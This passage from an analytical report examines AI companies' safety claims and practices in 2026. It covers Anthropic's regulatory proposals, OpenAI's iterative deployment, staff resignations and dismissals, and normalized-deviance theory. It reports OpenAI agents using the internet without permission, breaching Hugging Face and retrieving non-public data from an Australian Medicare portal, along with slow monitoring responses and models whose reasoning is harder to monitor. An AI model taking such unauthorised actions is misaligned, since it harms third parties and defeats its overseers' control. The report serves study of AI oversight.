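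A company known mainly for promising to cure cancer might attract people who are more impatient with delay than those who join a company known for caution. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups. The limited evidence available suggests that people who join for a mission don't simply defend the product. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

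Finally, a public claim can give staff an *accepted reason*, a phrase that ends an argument because everyone knows the boss agrees with it. An engineer who wants to postpone a fix can cite the mission instead of admitting to being short of time. Bosworth tried to supply such a reason in his Facebook memo, but the memo doesn't record anyone using it to refuse a fix. Staff can also all have a phrase available without basing decisions on it, as with GM's saying about safety and cost. Of the three effects, this one would matter most for specific harms, but it has the least evidence at AI developers.

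### Whether the talk is only for outsiders

A cynic would say that companies talk about benefits to please regulators and customers, and then decide on other grounds. Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody.

Some of the evidence suggests that AI companies shape their public statements strategically. Altman's emphasis changed with his audience, and some of the documents that De and colleagues collected are plainly addressed to customers, such as OpenAI's assurance to businesses that it doesn't train on their data by default. Even the companies' warnings may be timed to their advantage. Amodei published his latest proposals weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a policy professor who expects Democrats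 to regulate AI more actively than Republicans have.

A company that only wanted to please people would probably talk about benefits far more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that AI companies that dwell on benefits "can come off like propagandists". In January 2026 he published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that people are about to gain "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether they are mature enough to use it. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

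The warnings haven't made AI leaders popular in Washington either. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that they were becoming "a monumental political liability", and Terry (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's ideas. This unpopularity is only modest evidence that the warnings are sincere, since people who try to please an audience often fail.

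### The same leaders issue warnings

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. On 30 November, when several leaders again made public statements, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's capability that would change over time, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits in a short comment, *People must remain in control of the future*. He has a point, because a limit that can always move doesn't rule anything out until someone specifies it.

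Amodei's proposals are more concrete. By Stanton's account, he wants the law to require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally
- testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power for the government to block training as well as release
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to build its successors
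- some control over how fast AI advances across the industry

VandeHei and Allen put the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has postponed training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. The gap between the two waiting periods probably reflects competition, since a company loses ground to its rivals if it waits alone but not if the law requires them all to wait. The gap also gives a rough idea of how much delay Anthropic will accept on its own.

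The new essay also rejects the total comparison. Amodei recalls people asking whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if the chance of disaster were fixed. He calls this "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation" because developers can change the size of the risk, so how they build AI matters as well as whether they do. This reasoning is very close to the incremental comparison, but he doesn't apply it to a particular precaution by estimating its added benefits and drawbacks. He also still judges Anthropic as a whole against a world in which it never existed.

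David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. Lowe Doescher (2026) similarly argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

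The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to companies the law covers. Sacks is worried about the many small custom models that businesses use, whereas Amodei's list concerns frontier models. If Congress carefully distinguished between the two, most small companies would avoid the cost, but safety advocates would then object that small models are dangerous too, particularly those anyone can download and alter. Giving the government power to block internal training would also hurt Anthropic more than a start-up that doesn't train such large models. A self-interested company might still accept that if its rivals faced the same power.

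*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks had also called the alarm a political ploy by the major companies. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports a better argument from him, that companies that believe their own warnings don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay partly answers this. Amodei's fuller reply is that a single company that refuses to be careful can endanger the public, so he wants a law that covers everybody. This explains why he wants a law, but not why Anthropic's own wait is 14 days rather than 30.

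Whatever their motives, leaders who issue these warnings do pay attention to harm. But the harms they describe are mostly catastrophes, such as biological attacks or AI that escapes human control. A company can take those very seriously and still miss a smaller, specific harm that it could fix within a week, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Focusing on an enormous possible harm can lead a company to overlook smaller ones, just as focusing on an enormous benefit can.

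### What outsiders can infer

A company's statement is weak evidence of how it makes decisions if a company that behaved differently would probably have said the same thing. Suppose 95% of companies would say that their benefits vastly outweigh the risks, whether or not they weigh harms carefully. The statement would then be no evidence that a company is careful. Suppose also that 30% of careful companies would postpone a major training run for safety work, but only 10% of careless ones would. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should, after seeing it postpone a run, put the chance that it is careful at 75%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Anthropic's delay is better evidence of how carefully it weighs harms than any of its essays.

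Promises that outsiders can check fall in between. An embedded evaluator could find out whether Anthropic kept to its 14 days. Amodei also writes that if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him, so nobody could check whether Anthropic kept that promise.

A company's public statements can also show which arguments it considers respectable, and a change in their wording can be a reason to look for a change in policy. But they can't show that a claim of benefit led anyone to discount a harm. Altman's remark to the Senate would be evidence of that only if someone at OpenAI had used the same reasoning when deciding on a particular product, and the hearing transcript doesn't show whether anyone did.

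## Learning from deployment and the treatment of staff who object

OpenAI releases a model before anyone knows all its faults, watches how people use it and fixes what goes wrong. It calls this *iterative deployment*. The method depends on OpenAI's public claim of net benefit, that small failures now prevent larger ones later. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, announced in October 2026 that he had resigned, partly because he thought the failures were getting bigger.

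### OpenAI's argument for releasing early

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. It therefore treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, and at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company also argues that early release gives society time to adapt and people the benefits sooner.

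Experience partly supports the argument that developers learn about risks from deployment. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and over the next two years it found that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. Tests designed around those fears could easily have missed the other kinds of misuse.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent success. A new model that could work alone for very long periods misbehaved while some employees were using it, in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then let a limited number of staff use the model again. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions and missed only minor ones.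 OpenAI concluded that the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That conclusion seems fair, because only employees had access and OpenAI could withdraw the model at once.

OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future model may be "unacceptable even relative to benefits". In that case, it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. The phrase implies that OpenAI ordinarily weighs a model's risks against its benefits, although the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework make no provision for this.

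### When small failures prevent larger ones

The argument for early release is an incremental comparison between the harm that the release adds and the later harm that its lessons prevent. It works when failures are small and the company notices them quickly and can undo them.

A fault harms fewer people if the company notices it quickly. Suppose a fault harms 10 people a day and takes two days to repair once noticed. It harms 30 people if the company notices after one day, and 620 if the company notices after 60 days. OpenAI caught the flattery in its April 2025 ChatGPT update within days. But harm to a user who was slowly losing touch with reality was much harder to see, and restoring an earlier version of the software would not undo it.

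Failures also have to stay small as models improve. Suppose the harm from a typical failure grows by a factor of g from one generation of models to the next, and lessons from the last generation prevent a share r of failures. If nothing else changes, expected harm is multiplied by g × (1 − r), so it falls only if r is greater than 1 − 1/g.

| Growth in harm per failure | Share of failures the lessons must prevent |
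|---|---|
| 2 times | more than 50% |
| 5 times | more than 80% |
| 10 times | more than 90% |
| 100 times | more than 99% |

Nobody has measured g or r for AI models. OpenAI cautions that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which is a reason not to assume that r is close to 1.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice several failures by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The most serious was the break-in at Hugging Face during the hacking tests for which OpenAI had lowered its safeguards.

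Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The main attack came in the second week of July. OpenAI later admitted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

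*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned what its agents had done only about a week after the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. The same day it published the post about the value of iterative deployment, which does not mention Hugging Face.

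OpenAI can reasonably answer that this was a failure of testing, not of iterative deployment. The agents were in an internal evaluation, and a company that released its models much more slowly would still have to test them. But this answer also weakens OpenAI's argument. If a model can do damage outside the company before release, then releasing early to learn and testing carefully first both require the same containment, which OpenAI did not have in July.

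The Australian breach was less serious but took longer to come out. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.
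- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the weakness.

The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, so the government also lost some time. But OpenAI had taken 83 days to send the email, and had the incident on file for at least 29 of those. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken the company "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents give the June date. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

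OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. The description was accurate, and would have been normal for a flaw found by a researcher, but it put the weakness in the government's website ahead of the conduct of OpenAI's agent. GM's engineers had done something similar when they called a stalling car an inconvenience. An official who reads about a vulnerability will probably check the website first, as the Australian staff did.

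In the public accounts of these two incidents, nobody at OpenAI defends a decision by citing its models' benefits. The on-call staff's reasons on 27 June are not public. Poor monitoring and haste explain that decision at least as well as a belief in benefits would, and legal caution, an overloaded security team or a wish to avoid bad news could explain the 29 days. Finding the failures afterwards has also been expensive. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for signs of other incidents, and it had notified a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

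### David Robinson's objection

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). In The Atlantic on 3 October, he explained his resignation. He wrote that iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for trial and error, and that it "guarantees periodic failures". He thought these failures were getting bigger as the models became more capable, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

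The first half of that claim is true but proves little, because any method will sometimes fail unless the company never releases anything. The second half is the real objection. In the table's terms, Robinson thinks g is large and OpenAI's lessons are not keeping up. He doesn't measure this, and we can't measure it from the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI found many of them only in retrospect. But he read the test results for a dozen launches, so his impression deserves more weight than an outsider's.

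A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down.

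OpenAI says it agrees with the principle. On its safety page, it promises several layers of defence and names aerospace and nuclear power as models. So the dispute is largely about whether OpenAI does what it says, and the Hugging Face breach counts against it.

The comparison with aviation also supports planning less than Robinson suggests. Much of aviation's safety came from trial and error, with investigators learning from each crash and the industry retaining the lessons, and the 737 MAX was built by an industry full of the kind of experts he wants OpenAI to hire. Nuclear engineers can also work from well-understood physics. OpenAI makes a serious point that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and more planning does not remove that problem. This is a reason to learn from use in small, closely watched steps, but not much of a reason to take them quickly.

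An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its safety tests. That decision is much better evidence of the company's willingness to hold models back than a press statement. It does not answer Robinson's complaint about culture, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI always puts benefits ahead of safety.

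Robinson blames haste. He says he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance" to consider big changes, and he doesn't describe anyone citing the benefits of AI to overrule a safety concern. The benefit claim may still have had some effect, because a team that believes early release is a safety measure sees no conflict between speed and caution and could accept that belief as a reason to hurry. This is a guess that only records of particular launch decisions could confirm.

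Robinson's account has the usual weaknesses of a former employee's. He disclosed that he has hired a public relations firm. Online critics complained that people tend to raise moral objections after they have made their money. Even if that were true of him, it would be irrelevant to whether the failures are growing.

### The three dismissed researchers

Just before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and had studied why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni had worked on tests for misaligned behaviour.

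OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three dispute this in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story to the press about less monitorable models, and give an explanation for each of them:

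- Korbak dealt with METR during an investigation without precedent, for which OpenAI was still writing the rules.
- Balesni discussed limits on unmonitorable models with people at other organisations. He says senior colleagues supported the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for the access to end. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

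OpenAI and the researchers mainly disagree about whether the policies were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Both sides could be sincere if a written policy existed but the people working on the investigation had stopped following it with their managers' knowledge. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, pointed out that much depends on what kind of information the researchers allegedly mishandled. OpenAI's public statements do not specify this.

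*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three fired employees believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, which OpenAI denies. The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right, and it contains no benefit claim. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was secrecy, which any company with valuable research would want to protect, and no product decision was at stake. The dismissals therefore can't meet the three-part test.

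The dismissals may still affect later decisions. Even if OpenAI is right about every detail, its remaining safety staff would have learned that talking to outside evaluators can get them fired, and if they don't know what is allowed, the safest course is to say less. GM's engineers also became careful about what they wrote down. The letter asks OpenAI to set out exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and would help even if the dismissals were justified. The letter also asks OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and not to make its models harder to monitor.

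### Warnings about unreleased models

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Bot Mutiny recounts that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he warned of human extinction and thought neither company was acting responsibly. It also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

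Coxon and at least one senior person who stayed agree that the danger is large. They seem to disagree about whether working at Anthropic makes it larger or smaller, which returns to the argument about less careful rivals. Coxon's charge is in effect a claim that the whole enterprise does net harm. It doesn't identify a particular fix that Anthropic refused, so it is weak evidence that the company discounted a specific harm.

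In November the worry turned out to be much more widespread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to its opening, reprinted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), many employees at both companies no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of Mills's sources thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

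OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. The Hugging Face breach supports this last point, since the model that did most of the damage, one of two involved, was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

Accounts from unnamed insiders are weak evidence, but two dozen are better than one. These accounts also differ from the earlier cases. At Thiokol and in the April 2025 launch, people raised a concern and the organisation went ahead. Here the companies had not released the models, so the objections may have been working. If the companies later released the models anyway, competition would be enough to explain it. To show that a claim of benefit had led to the release, one would need a record of somebody answering these employees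 by citing the cures or discoveries that the models would bring.

### Whether AI companies are normalizing deviance

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting towards disaster in the way Vaughan described at NASA, with no villain and no conscious trade-off. They take four mechanisms from research on Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and say that all four now operate simultaneously in AI companies. The events of 2026 fit some of these mechanisms much better than others.

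Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues say it has shifted the burden of proof in AI development exactly as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before there was a chatbot industry. The April 2025 launch, which went ahead despite testers' unease because the numbers were good, is better evidence than any of them. The shelved launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against their claim.

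**False assurance from prior success** is the statistical mistake of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. A company that has released 20 models without a catastrophe can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 14% per release, and only if the next model is no more dangerous than the others. It's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way about its agents. The May sighting and the June alert look like the start of a Challenger-style series, in which staff notice a warning and judge it acceptable, but two warnings in a month are a short series. There is also no public evidence that the people who made the June decision relied on the May sighting, or even knew about it.

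Structural secrecy, which Vaughan found at NASA, is the best match because each group knew about only part of the problem. One team at OpenAI saw the agents' behaviour in May, another handled the alert in June, and the researchers running the test got no useful warning from the monitoring system.

The last mechanism, **erosion of independent oversight**, fits AI companies badly. Boeing's regulator gradually came to rely on Boeing's own staff, whereas AI companies have mostly written and enforced their own rules from the beginning, so there was little oversight to erode. If anything, oversight grew in 2026, when OpenAI gave METR and another research group about 1,300 records of its agents' actions and reasoning. The dismissed researchers fear that OpenAI will now reverse this, which would be erosion.

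A bigger problem is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that such cases show how the mechanisms work and not how often they lead to failure. But the cases also can't show whether production pressure makes disaster more likely. If 90% of organisations that handle dangerous technology were under heavy production pressure, someone who picked three disasters would find it in all three 73% of the time, even if it had nothing to do with causing them. To learn whether pressure matters, a researcher would have to check whether similar organisations that avoided disaster were under less of it.

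The paper also cites a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of normalized deviance in every industry. This answers the objection that three cases are too few, but it also makes the theory less useful for prediction, because most companies in those industries had no major accident.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that researchers' departures and revised safety policies could equally come from organisations that are learning. They suggest that a company that is learning should change its rules when new safety information arrives, while one that is drifting should loosen them when competitors move. OpenAI's 2025 clause allowing it to adjust its requirements after a rival's release fits drift, but its tighter security and slower training after the Hugging Face breach fit learning. Outsiders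 can apply this test, though a handful of revisions is too few to decide the matter.

Normalized deviance would also leave little need for a benefit claim, since people who no longer see a harm don't have to excuse it. Iterative deployment may be an exception. If OpenAI releases a model and nothing goes wrong, it can conclude that the model was safe. If something does go wrong and OpenAI repairs it, it can conclude that the method works, as it did in July. Because OpenAI can count both results in the method's favor, it can easily keep believing in the method as failures accumulate. OpenAI could avoid this by stating in advance what would count against the method, such as a failure that it did not notice for a week.

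### Written answers and the power to halt a release

The paper proposes that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship. In April 2025, this would have required someone at OpenAI to explain in writing why the testers' unease did not justify a week's delay. The answer might have been good, but it would have needed to compare the delay with the possible harm, and a general remark about how much users liked ChatGPT would have looked inadequate.

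Company lawyers will dislike the idea for the same reason GM's lawyers disliked the Ivey memo. Aviation partly avoids this problem with a system for reporting incidents anonymously and without blame, and Barkett and colleagues recommend one for AI. That would help people report problems but would not protect the manager who has to sign the answer, so the proposal probably needs to be backed by law.

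They also want a safety organisation that can delay or stop a release even if the product side objects. This might have stopped the April 2025 update. It would have helped less on 27 June 2026, when the staff on call considered stopping the test and decided against it. Those staff seem to have lacked information, including what another team saw in May, more than authority.

A safety office would also have a bias. If it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for benefits, it will stop too many releases. The people harmed by this will be hard to identify, just as it is hard to tell which crash victims a better car would have saved. The office should therefore have to write down its reasons too.

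The most promising proposal would keep iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model in stages and learns from each. But the company would need positive evidence of safety before moving to the next stage, instead of moving on unless somebody proved there was a danger. OpenAI came close to this with its long-running model, when it paused access and restored it only after testing the repairs. The proposal also calls for an independent decision-maker, but OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough.
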